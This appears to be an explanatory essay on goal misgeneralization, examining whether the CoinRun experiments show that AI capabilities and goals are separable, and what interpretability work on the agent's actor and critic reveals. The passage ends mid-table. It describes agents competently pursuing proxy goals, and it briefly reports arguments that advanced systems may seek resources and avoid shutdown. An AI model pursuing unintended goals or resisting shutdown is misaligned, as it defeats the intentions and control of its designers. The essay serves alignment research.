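# Goal misgeneralization as evidence that AI capabilities and goals are separable

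## The results and the two readings of them

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it for something its designers did not intend. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play it on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the network still steered the character competently past gaps and enemies, but the character generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Many readers have concluded that an AI system's capabilities and goals are separate. Whether the experiments support that conclusion depends on what "separate" means, and people have used the word for at least three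 different claims.

### Reward, policy and proxy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen), chooses an action such as a step or a jump, and then receives the next observation together with a number, the reward. In CoinRun, the reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The agent's *policy* is the learned rule that turns what it observes into its next action. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in situation s, and the goal of training is to find the π with the highest expected total reward. A neural network computes the policy. Its settings are random at first, so the character moves aimlessly. Over many runs, the training algorithm adjusts the settings to make actions that led to reward more likely.

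The reward in CoinRun is a number outside the network. The training algorithm uses it to select which of the network's settings to strengthen, but no one ever writes the goal into the network, and the finished network can play without any reward.

This allows a mismatch between two objectives. The *intended objective* is what the designers rewarded and wanted, here reaching the coin. The *behavioural objective* is the goal the agent appears to pursue, judging by what it does. If the experimenters had instead given 10 points for reaching the right-hand end and nothing for the coin, every training run would have earned the same points, because the coin was always at the end. The coin reward, R, and the end-of-level reward, R′, agree on every run the algorithm processes, so no adjustment to the network can depend on which one the designers had in mind. The right-hand end is a *proxy*, something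 that goes together with the reward in training but can separate from it later. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended objective, or that give more frequent feedback.

Only a change of conditions can expose the difference. Situations are *out of distribution* when they differ systematically from those in training. CoinRun generates its levels with a program, so a level with the coin at the end can be new to the agent but still in distribution, while a level with the coin halfway along is out of distribution. When conditions change in this way, an agent may have a *capability failure*, in which it gets stuck, dies or acts incoherently. Or it may show goal misgeneralization, competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one even though the training reward was correct.

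Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it still navigated the obstacles well, but it followed the partner, incurring repeated penalties.

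### Three claims in one phrase

The weakest reading of the claim that capabilities and goals are separable is that an agent can competently pursue the wrong goal. This is a claim about behaviour, and one good example, such as CoinRun, is enough to establish it.

A stronger, structural claim is that skill and goal are distinct parts of the system, so that someone could change one without changing the other. An asymmetry claim is that skills carry over to new situations more readily than intended goals do.

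The behavioural claim does not imply the structural one, because a system with no separate goal inside it can behave the same way. Shah and colleagues' definition does not require the model to have an internal representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, which is the learning of an internal process that itself searches for ways to satisfy some objective. They also write that reinforcement learning "allows us to formally distinguish capabilities and goals", which they match roughly to understanding how the environment works and understanding what it rewards. But that distinction belongs to the mathematics of the task. A reinforcement-learning task consists of a rule for what happens next and a rule for what is rewarded, and a researcher can change either one alone. The network maps pixels to actions, and training does not require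 it to keep the two kinds of information separate.

The asymmetry claim does not follow either. It is a claim about frequency, and the CoinRun test changed only the coin's position. Gaps, enemies and jumps worked as before. Training had also constantly varied the layout of the levels but never the coin's position, so the agent had plenty of practice at generalizing its skill and none at generalizing its goal. Someone who weakened the character's jump and left the coin where it was would probably see the reverse, with the character heading the right way and falling into holes. In actual experiments with the sphere-visiting agent, too, whether its skill survived depended on which change the experimenters chose.

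Observers can also more easily spot a competent agent with the wrong goal than an agent that has kept its goal but lost its skill. The second kind of agent mostly flails, so observers can't tell what its goal is. A collection of striking cases will therefore contain more of the first kind, whatever the true rates are.

### Who draws the stronger conclusions

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing groups of AI agents through rules, monitoring and sanctions, partly because they think training cannot reliably fix an agent's goals. They call the misgeneralization experiments the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence" and summarize them as showing that "capabilities generalize while goals do not". They treat misgeneralization as a second way, alongside mesa-optimization, that models acquire internal goals that diverge from their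 developers' and persist through further training.

The game agents don't provide enough evidence for this. The summary turns the asymmetry claim into something like a law, based on cases that researchers built or selected because the goal failed. Its references to internal goals depend on the structural claim. One of the agents that Pierucci and colleagues cite, a tree-cutter from Shah and colleagues' paper, weakens the claim about persistence. That agent cut down all the trees in its world, then learned to cut sustainably as training continued.

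Other uses of the results require only the behavioural claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, uses the coin story to illustrate how a model may draw an incorrect general lesson from its training data.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, take a position between the two readings. They explain why the distinction would matter by describing a policy with two learned parts. A dynamics model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next situation from the last one and the action taken. A reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), scores situations. The policy plans by predicting where different courses of action would lead and choosing the one that scores best. Improving the dynamics model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the policy plans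 more competently towards the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that advanced systems will probably plan towards internally represented goals, and that they may seek resources and avoid shutdown as a result. Their definition allows a single network to do this without visibly separate parts. They call the extent to which existing single-network policies do so "an important open question". The structure in their argument is therefore a forecast, and CoinRun illustrates what could go wrong if the forecast holds.

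The boldest use of the asymmetry claim is to argue that capabilities will outrun alignment, meaning that AI systems will become far more capable without their conduct improving to match. Nate Soares gave a well-known version in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), using human evolution as his model. Natural selection favoured apes that ate and mated, but when their descendants became able to reason, they invented condoms rather than reasoning about how to spread their genes.

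Demonstrations like CoinRun play a small part in this debate, and even people setting out the case for the asymmetry have counted them as weak support. The case rests mostly on general arguments. One is that false beliefs and bad plans lead to failure more reliably than any training process penalizes wrong aims. Another is that there may be simple principles behind general intelligence but no comparably simple principle behind doing what people mean. A third is that there may be essentially one way to be generally capable, which is compatible with any goal. This third argument assumes the structural claim that capabilities and goals are separable. Opponents dispute that assumption, arguing that the capable systems people can actually build may not divide this way at all.

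The case can also be made without game agents. Almost any training task, even a badly designed one, pushes a model somewhat towards being smart, but only a precisely designed one pushes it towards the intended aim. Errors of skill also tend to show up in results. If a delivery planner has a wrong figure for road speeds, its vans arrive late, which gives it a discrepancy to correct. A slightly wrong aim doesn't make any van late, and the planner will follow the aims it already has when it corrects itself. This argument could be right or wrong regardless of the CoinRun result. Beren Millidge's *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) takes the opposite view of the asymmetry, on the ground that judging outcomes is probably easy.

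Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals misgeneralize to some degree but doubts that much follows from this. He objects that many of the examples depend on very simple systems, and that misgeneralization lessens as systems grow more capable and meet a broader range of environments. The experiments give some support to the claim about environments, since Langosco and colleagues found that the error became rarer when training varied the coin's position. His evidence about capability is thinner. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests they open, as another of the game agents tended to do, and the model explained why that would be a mistake. But explaining a mistake is a skill, and the CoinRun agent was skilled and still pursued the wrong goal.

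### Two agents that run past the coin

There are two readings of the CoinRun agent. On the *separable reading*, it has general skills that could serve many goals, and a separate goal that happened to turn out wrong. On the *context-bound reading*, the skill the agent retained and its wrong goal both consist of habits triggered by features of the training situation, and the habits kept working because most of those features were still present.

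The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that some discussions of AI treat a model as having a "goal-achieving engine" and a "goal slot", so that changing what is in the slot would smoothly redirect the engine. In *Clean vs messy goal directedness* he calls such a system clean and contrasts it with messier ones that do not divide so neatly into these parts. He considers it "a very open question" which kind training produces. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope offer an answer in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that an AI system learns "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", and that talk of its goal is a way for people to summarize the resulting behaviour.

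A toy version shows how little we can conclude from moving the coin. The level is ten squares long, with a gap at square 5. The character starts on square 1 and can step one square or jump two. In training, the coin is always on square 10, against the wall.

Agent A has a stored target and a route-finder that uses a map to work out a sequence of moves to it. Training has set the target to "the right-hand wall". Agent B follows rules under which it jumps if there is a gap ahead and otherwise goes right. It has no map or stored target.

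In training, both agents take three steps, a jump and four more steps, and both get the coin. If the coin is moved to a ledge above square 3, where a jump straight up would reach it, Agent A computes a route to the wall and Agent B applies its rules. Both make the same eight moves as before and run under the coin. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the result's probabilities under each. Here the ratio is 1, so an observer who thought A and B equally likely before the test should still think so.

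B is oversimplified. Two rules could not play CoinRun from raw pixels, though a network can hold many more. B's goal is also replaceable to a limited extent. Changing "right" to "left" would make it run competently to the other end of the level, provided the gap rule works in both directions. But those are the only two goals it can be given, and "the ledge above square 3" is not one of them. Separability is a matter of degree, and a real network could fall anywhere between A and B.

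General arguments about training support both readings. Belrose and Pope, quoting Millidge, point out that full separation is inefficient, because the system has to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case another goal needs it. CoinRun always rewarded the same thing, so its training gave no direct reward for a route-finder that could serve other targets. However, Pierucci and colleagues repeat the argument that varied environments favour a compact search procedure over an ever longer list of special rules, and CoinRun's levels are varied. Neither argument is strong enough to settle the question without examining the trained agent.

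Even a system with a designated slot for its goal may not fully separate skill from goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* concerns agents that generate explicit targets and then evaluate them.

The 2025 work calls the split between capability and goal "a sensible abstraction from a behavioral standpoint", but notes that evaluating a target requires understanding whether and how the agent could reach it. Judging this better reduces both capability failures and goal failures.

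### Four tests that could tell them apart

Other experiments would separate A from B where the moved coin does not.

| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the target: write "the ledge above square 3" into the agent, without retraining | Goes to the ledge | Has nowhere to hold the new target |
| Change the conditions the skill relies on: make the gap too wide to jump and add a bridge that starts behind the agent | Turns back and takes the bridge | Jumps and falls in |
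| Reward a new goal: pay for the ledge and resume training | Learns fast, since only the slot must change | Learns slowly, since many rules must change |
| Vary the surroundings: add open ground beyond the wall and start the agent there | Turns back to the wall | Runs right, away from the wall |

Swapping the target is a case of *retargeting*, which means making a trained agent pursue a different target by changing something inside it, without retraining. It requires access to the network's internals. One successful swap would not show that the slot accepts targets in general, as B's "left" and "right" illustrate.

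If the experimenters secretly shortened the agent's jump instead of widening the gap, A would plan with the old jump length and fall in just as B does. So a fall is weak evidence for B, but a detour that the agent never practised is good evidence for something like A.

The speed of learning depends on how similar the new goal is to the old one. B already responds to gaps, so it has a head start over an untrained network on any task with gaps. A fair comparison would include an untrained network as a baseline and several new goals, some more similar to the old one than others.

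*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also describes a method of changing an agent's environment and inferring its intentions from how it adapts. The inference assumes that observers can make enough interventions, and a few may not be enough. Brown and Young (2026) made many in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. They fitted one score per object to part of an agent's choices. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. These results rule out agents that simply act at random in new situations. They fit an agent like A with a ranked list of targets in its slot. They would fit an agent like B equally well if some shapes triggered its habits more strongly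 than others, and Brown and Young did find that shape tended to influence the choices more than colour did.

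## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

Langosco and colleagues moved only the coin, which makes their experiment easy to follow but limits what the result can show about the agent's skill.

### The game, the training and the result

The character starts at the left of a level, and the picture scrolls along with it. This version of CoinRun is part of a collection of games called Procgen, whose documentation, *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*, lists the hazards as stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and deadly chasms. Reaching the coin earns the reward of 10 and ends the run. In training, the coin was next to the wall at the far right of the level.

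The team trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The network has two outputs. The *actor* gives a probability for each possible action, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the critic's estimate. It makes the action more probable if the reward was higher than estimated and less probable if it was lower, and it limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.999, so a coin 200 steps away is worth about 8.2 instead of 10. Training therefore favours reaching the right-hand end quickly as well as safely.

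*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, an average of 2,000 steps per level. Training took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

For the test, the team put the coin at a random place the character could reach. The agent ran to the end of the level and sometimes hit the coin by accident on the way. Langosco and colleagues report that this behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run.

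Their network had no memory, so once the coin had scrolled off the screen, the agent had no way to know it was there. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, because Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that did have memory, and their agent also went to the end of the level and typically ignored the coin. They reserved almost 100 million generated levels for training and tested only on later ones, so the agent had never seen any of the test levels. In their published videos, it dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end without the coin and stays there until time runs out.

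### How many coins a blind run would collect

An agent that ignored coins would still collect some of them, because coins often lie in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore computed a baseline from how often a policy would get the coin if it couldn't see it. They compared this baseline with the rate of goal misgeneralization, meaning the share of test levels on which the agent missed the coin and reached the end. The rate was below the baseline even for the agent that had never encountered a randomly placed coin in training. Taken at face value, this means that the agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still influenced its behavior somewhat.

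The gap could also come from how the team counted. A policy that ignores the coin might play 100 test levels, ending 40 by touching the coin by accident, dying or stalling on 10, and reaching the far wall without the coin on 50. It has missed the coin on 60 levels, but only 50 of those count as goal misgeneralization. If the baseline counts all 60 misses and the score counts only the 50, the policy comes out ten points below its own baseline. Langosco and colleagues do not say how deaths enter into their baseline, so the gap is weak evidence that the agent is drawn to the coin.

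Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same agent with the coin visible and invisible. It earned nearly identical rewards in both conditions. Deaths lower the reward in both, so they can't create a difference between them. The results are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 attempts at levels for each. That is enough to reveal a strong attraction to coins, but a very slight one could go unnoticed.

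In *CoinRun*, a paper about fixing goal misgeneralization, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent collected the coin slightly more often than a policy that ignored the screen. They trained the agent for as long as Langosco and colleagues had and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin on 59.13% of the levels. The baseline policy, which switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, collected it on 55.50%. Sampling error on 50,000 levels is only about 0.2 percentage points, so the difference of 3.63 points is unlikely to be luck.

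Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the trained agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent that survives longer passes more coins. In one of their examples, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall forever while the coin is visible behind it.

Survival can account for the trained policy's excess over the blind one, but the excess is surprisingly small. To collect a coin in passing, a policy has to survive until it reaches the coin and then touch it. If both policies were equally likely to touch a coin they passed, the blind one must have survived as far as the coin 94% as often as the trained one (55.50 divided by 59.13), which is a lot for a policy that jumps at random among lethal obstacles. Perhaps the levels are easy to survive up to the point where the average coin lies, or perhaps constant random jumping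 hits coins that the trained agent passes underneath. Either way, the number of coins collected is a poor measure of how skilfully the agent plays.

Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the original paper's, and that one of its authors confirmed the two teams had used different baselines. The random mover differs from the trained agent both in skill and in any response to coins, so the 3.63 points reflect both. Making the coin invisible changes only whether the agent can see the coin. The agent may still be weakly attracted to coins at short range, but these figures don't suggest that it goes after them. For comparison, an agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained further to go after the coin collected it on 71.70% of levels.

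### Where the team counted the deaths

Whether the agent kept its capabilities has to be measured separately. Langosco and colleagues count a run as a capability failure if the agent reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. They say they measured these failures on the *training* levels, most of which had the coin in its usual place, and goal misgeneralization on the test levels.

In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues instead write that they deployed the agents in the test environment, with the coin always in a random position, and then give the frequencies of both outcomes. jbkjr and Langosco (2021) describe it the same way in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a post presenting the same project. The team may have measured again for the later paper or corrected a mistaken description. The later paper's appendix doesn't settle this, because it contains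 the training settings and training reward curves but no count of deaths on levels with a moved coin.

If the later description is right, the rate of capability failure is evidence only about familiar conditions and doesn't show whether the agent's skill survived a change. The moved-coin levels still provide some evidence of skill, because the team counted a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent reached the end of the level. The missing figure is the share of moved-coin levels on which the agent died or got stuck.

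That share is probably not zero. Armstrong and colleagues show one test level where their ordinary agent stays at the left and never gets past the monsters. This is a capability failure by Langosco and colleagues' definition. On the same level, the agent that had learned to seek coins jumped straight to the coin.

A later study, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), checked more carefully. It separates levels where the intended objective and the proxy call for different behaviour from levels where they don't. A low score on the first kind could mean a wrong goal or incompetence, so the researchers also scored the agents on the proxy, which they had never used as a reward in training. In one of their games, a maze with keys and chests, they counted the keys the agent was carrying. An agent that earns little reward but collects many keys still has the skill to collect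 them. The equivalent for CoinRun would be the share of moved-coin levels on which the agent reaches the far wall, with runs that a coin cut short counted separately.

### What moving the coin left alone

Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, commented under the post by jbkjr and Langosco that he especially liked the CoinRun example because it is particularly clear there that "the capabilities are robust but the objective is not". But if the agent ignores coins, moving the coin changes nothing that its running and jumping depend on, so even a perfect count would leave open whether those capabilities are robust.

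Let c be the coin's position and x everything else the agent observes. A policy that ignores coins satisfies π(a | x, c) = π(a | x), so its action probabilities are the same wherever the coin is. It will take the same route through a level, with the same chance of falling into a chasm, until it happens to touch the coin and the run ends. The equation therefore guarantees that its skill generalizes to new coin positions. The test was out of distribution for the goal but almost entirely in distribution for the skill.

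"Almost" is needed because a real network may not ignore coins completely. A coin in an unfamiliar place changes some pixels, and small pixel changes can disrupt these agents. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) took an agent with a 96.2% success rate on its training levels and altered its images imperceptibly, in ways chosen to discourage the action it was about to take. Its success rate fell to 77.4%. A misplaced coin is a much milder change, but it could still have confused the agent, and mostly it didn't. This is slight evidence that the agent's skill is robust.

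The agent also faces a new situation at the end of the level. In training, a run that got that far ended at once because the coin was there. In the test, there is no coin at the wall, so the game continues. This is the only part of the test in which the agent's whole situation is unfamiliar, and its behaviour there doesn't distinguish between the two readings. An agent with a stored goal of being at the right-hand end would have no reason to leave, and an agent with a habit of pressing right and jumping would keep doing that.

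The usual reply to the objection is that CoinRun constantly tests skill, because a program generates the levels. Koch and colleagues make this reply in a footnote. They say a natural interpretation of their result is that the agent has learned a "robust capability" to avoid obstacles and get through levels. They add that Procgen was designed to test this kind of generalization.

The reply has some merit, because agents often fail to carry their skill over to new layouts. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes experiments on randomly generated mazes and on a CoinRun variant with several coins scattered across platforms. The agents overfitted strongly in both games, doing much better on training levels than on new ones. In the mazes, a sizeable gap remained even after training on 20,000 levels. An agent that gets through new CoinRun levels has therefore learned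 something more useful than a list of routes.

Each new level rearranges familiar saws, enemies and chasms, and the way forward is always to the right. The toy Agent B, which jumps at gaps and otherwise goes right, could also handle any number of new levels made from gaps and flat ground. Success on new layouts rules out memorized routes, but it doesn't show whether the agent has a general ability to get around or a large stock of well-practised responses.

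The 2021 project may have included a harder test of the skill by accident. In a footnote, jbkjr and Langosco mention that they also tried a CoinRun model published by OpenAI, and that it too ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Jacob Hilton, the first author of the study that had analysed the model, pointed out in a comment that it was trained on the original version of the game but tested on the Procgen version. The Procgen version leaves out the character's velocity, which the original painted onto the image, and its documentation says this makes the game significantly more difficult. So the model apparently lost information it had been trained with and still found its way to the end. That is better evidence of a robust skill than the tests with a moved coin, although it rests on a footnote that gives no success rate.

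### Tests that would strain the skill

A proper test would change something that the running and jumping rely on. An obvious option is to mirror the levels, so that the character starts at the right and must run left, with every obstacle reversed. No one appears to have published such a test of the CoinRun agent, and its result could be hard to interpret. If the agent's goal is simply to get as far right as possible, it starts a mirrored level already there, and it might press against the wall behind it even if it could run left well.

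New obstacles would avoid this problem because they don't change the direction of travel. The designers could add a platform that sinks when the character stands on it, or an enemy that is harmless from behind. An agent that can work out the consequences of its moves should get past at least some of these if it can see how they behave, whereas an agent that relies on practised responses should do well only where a new obstacle resembles an old one.

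*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (2024) contains the nearest published experiment on CoinRun. The researchers trained agents on 500 levels, then moved them to harder levels with new enemies. These agents use a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens in the game, and the researchers examined each world model's reconstructed images of the harder levels. The paper's own method captured the new enemies, but the competing methods did not. An agent can hardly dodge an enemy that is missing from its world model. However, this result concerns the reconstructed images, not how many agents survived, and the agents were of a different type from the one that ran past the coin.

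In slides for their conference presentation, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's picture. The agent can no longer play competently, even though the level, the physics and the coin stay the same. A person would adjust to the new contrast within moments.

Lee and colleagues measured how much a change of appearance can lower an agent's success rate. They trained an agent on a single level until it succeeded every time, then changed only the style of the background, and its success rate fell to 34.6%. In a larger experiment, they trained agents on 500 levels using half of the game's visual themes and tested them on 1,000 levels using the other half. An agent whose training included *cutout*, a technique that blanks out patches of the training images, succeeded on 39.8% of the new levels. The coin was always at the far right, so an agent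 that aimed only to reach the end would also have collected it, which means these failures were due to a lack of skill.

Lee and colleagues could also prevent much of the drop in performance. They passed the training images through a filter whose settings kept changing at random, which altered colours and textures but left the layout recognizable. Trained this way, the agent that saw a single level succeeded 78.1% of the time against new backgrounds, and the agent that saw 500 levels succeeded 58.7% of the time with the new themes. The skill held up better when training varied the game's appearance, much as an agent learns to go for the coin when training varies the coin's position. In CoinRun, whether skills and goals generalize seems to depend on what the training varied, which counts against the idea that skills generalize by nature and goals don't.

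These figures don't transfer directly to the agent that ran past the coin, which had trained on 200 times as many levels. An agent that fails under strange colours may also have a general skill but misperceive what is on the screen. The toy Agent A plans its route on a map, and if a change of contrast garbled the map, A would fall into holes just as B would. To tell whether perception or planning is at fault, an experimenter would have to give the agent correct information about the objects on the screen and then change how the game works.

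*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) includes an experiment of this kind on other video games. Some of its agents work from a description of the objects in the game instead of raw pixels, so changes of colour had very little effect on them. But they still could not solve most of the versions with altered gameplay, even though the alterations made the games simpler and human players do as well or better on such versions. The researchers conclude that the agents had failed to "learn to select actions for the right reasons". Poor perception can't be the main explanation for these agents' failures, and the result fits a stock of practised responses better than a general ability to plan. CoinRun's generated levels may teach an agent more than that, but moving the coin could not show whether they do.

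## What the CoinRun agent's network responds to

The agent's behaviour on the moved-coin levels fits both readings, so some researchers have looked inside the network. If the simplest form of the separable reading is right, the network should contain one goal that the agent's running and jumping serve. Langosco and colleagues found instead that the actor and the critic favour different things.

### Why the agent can act against its own critic

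The actor and the critic share an image-processing network, so both use the same features of the picture. During play, only the actor's output affects what the agent does. As jbkjr and Langosco point out, the policy can therefore choose actions that its own critic rates as poor.

The critic does its work during training. Let V(s) be its estimate in situation s, r the reward for one step and s′ the next situation. In its simplest form, the algorithm's measure of how well an action turned out is

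A = r + 0.999 × V(s′) − V(s).

(The team used a variant that blends this measure over many steps.) Suppose the coin is 100 steps to the right and the critic is accurate, so that V is about 9.05. A step to the right then gives A = 0, and a step to the left gives A ≈ −0.018, so the algorithm makes the step to the left less probable. The same calculation favors right over left almost everywhere in the level, so the actor can learn to prefer right without detecting where the coin is.

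The critic needs more information than that, because it has to estimate how far away the reward is. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that the actor and critic may therefore work best with different features when they share a network. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that accurate value estimates can require details of a particular level, such as its background, that are irrelevant to choosing actions.

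Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the difference on the Procgen games. They gave the actor and the critic separate image-processing networks and compared each with a shared one. The critic's network held 35% more information than the shared network about which level the agent was on, and the actor's held 20% less. Information linking one moment to the next more than quadrupled in the critic's network and almost vanished from the actor's. The CoinRun agent's shared network can't split in this way, but training still pushes it to serve both the actor and the critic. That would explain why its two outputs came to respond to different things, since a wall at the end of the level is a strong sign that reward is close but doesn't help the agent decide which way to run.

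### The critic's wall and the actor's direction

Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's estimates over 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The average was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere. Having a coin in view made no discernible difference at any stage.

They also mapped which pixels the estimate was most sensitive to. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are harder to interpret than the averages because saws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate when they should have lowered it, so the team looked only at the size of each effect. They acknowledge that the coin might still matter somewhat.

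Training could not have settled how much credit the coin should get. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of a different CoinRun network, illustrates the problem with a toy example. Suppose the network's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Any two numbers that sum to 2 fit the training levels equally well, including 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall, which is roughly what Langosco and colleagues' critic seems to have learned.

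It is debatable whether the high value the critic assigns to the wall counts as a goal. The critic's output is a prediction of reward, and in training it was a good one. Langosco and colleagues describe the critic as having a proxy objective, in line with their rough equation of goals with understanding what is rewarded. It would be just as natural to call the error a gap in the agent's knowledge. Someone who walks to a bakery that has moved has a false belief about where the bread is, but still wants bread. On this interpretation, the critic's error is a failure of capability.

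The team next tested whether the actor's behavior matches the critic's value estimates. They replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one that the character could pass through. If the two matched, the character would stop at the wall, or come back to it after overshooting. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around the 35th step, just short of the wall, and the character kept going right.

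The network therefore has two different proxies for the coin, "move right" in the actor and "reach the wall" in the critic. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's proxy a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

Toy Agent B would have kept running through the wall, as the real agent did, while toy Agent A would have turned back because its stored target is the wall. But Agent A would also have kept running if its stored target had been "as far right as possible", so the test rules out the wall as the stored goal but doesn't rule out every stored goal. The test also put both outputs in a situation that never occurred in training.

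The disagreement would start to affect the agent's behaviour if training resumed with the permeable wall in place. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it. Stepping through then gives an advantage of A ≈ −3, so the algorithm would make that step less likely. Training would teach the actor to stay at the wall until the lack of reward there corrected the critic's estimate. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour would conclude that the goal had changed, even though the reward had stayed the same.

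### A coin feature that depends on its surroundings

The coin did seem to affect the network that Hilton and colleagues studied. They took the third of its five convolutional layers, which process the image, and calculated how much each part of that layer's activity raised or lowered the critic's estimate. They then compressed these contributions into a few recurring patterns, which they call features, and looked at the images where each was strongest. One feature responded strongly to coins, and others responded to saws or to enemies moving left.

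On ordinary levels, coins raised the critic's estimated chance of completing the level. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, once raised it too, from 95% to 98% for a single step.

When jbkjr and Langosco tried this OpenAI model, it also ran past misplaced coins. They applied the same analysis to it on levels with moved coins, and the coins generally no longer raised the estimate. Several features responded to images containing coins, but some of these also responded to saws or coloured ground, and none picked out coins in all surroundings. They called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

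In a comment under their post, Jacob Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He was more cautious about the features, partly because the two versions of the game differ. The coin feature also responded to part of the velocity display that the Procgen version leaves out, so the image had changed in a relevant way before anyone moved a coin.

Hilton also objected to how they had selected the features. They used the moved-coin levels both to pick the most important features and to measure their effect, so the original coin feature might still have been active but too weak to be selected. He suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on the altered ones. Even if the coin feature did turn out weaker there, the earlier layers might be responding less to a misplaced coin, or the later layers might be giving that response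 less weight, and he expected a mixture of the two.

The example images can also mislead, because they are the most extreme ones for each feature. A feature that gives coins only a little weight can still have coins in most of its examples. One of Hilton and colleagues' features had a saw in every example but often responded to platforms with no saw on them. This effect may partly explain why coins seem to be spread across several features.

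Still, there is a reason to expect the network's coin feature to depend on context. Hilton and colleagues propose that understandable features tend to arise at a given level of detail only if training is varied at that level. The network developed features for saws and enemies, whose positions varied during training. But the coin was always beside a wall at the end of the level, so nothing in training distinguished "coin" from "coin beside a wall at the end". They regard their hypothesis as highly unproven, but the results of the moved-coin analysis match what it would predict.

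Later work on CoinRun agents suggests the same. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert agent whenever its action probabilities showed high uncertainty. The agent mostly handed over control at the far wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely did so when it met the coin mid-level.

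Trinh and colleagues then trained a second policy on the moved-coin levels to decide when the expert should take over. A version that received the raw image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Another version received the output of the original agent's penultimate layer, the last stage of processing before its action probabilities. It called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often were. They conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all.

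That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The penultimate layer serves to produce an action, so earlier layers may detect a coin that later ones discard. The second policy might also have learned the ledge strategy because it worked well enough, even if some trace of the coin was available. A more direct check would be to train a simple classifier on each layer's activity to detect whether a coin is present. The network could also carry this information without a dedicated feature. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that a network trained to fetch keys and a gem marked its current target by the strength of activity in shared channels. Still, Trinh and colleagues' result is decent evidence that little information about the coin reaches the part of the network that picks actions.

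Other recent work adds little on this point. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares what five kinds of CoinRun agent attend to, but it trained each agent on only ten levels for a million steps, while Langosco and colleagues trained theirs for 200 million. Hilton and colleagues had already found that training on as few as 100 levels dramatically reduced their ability to interpret a network's features.

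### Blinding the network to saws and enemies

Features also offer a way to examine the agent's skill. Hilton and colleagues edited their network by hand to remove one feature at a time. If v is the direction in the layer's activity that corresponds to a feature, the edit multiplies the input to the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²,

which deletes the part of the activity lying along v and leaves the rest alone. They retrained nothing. They then ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed the character.

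| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other |
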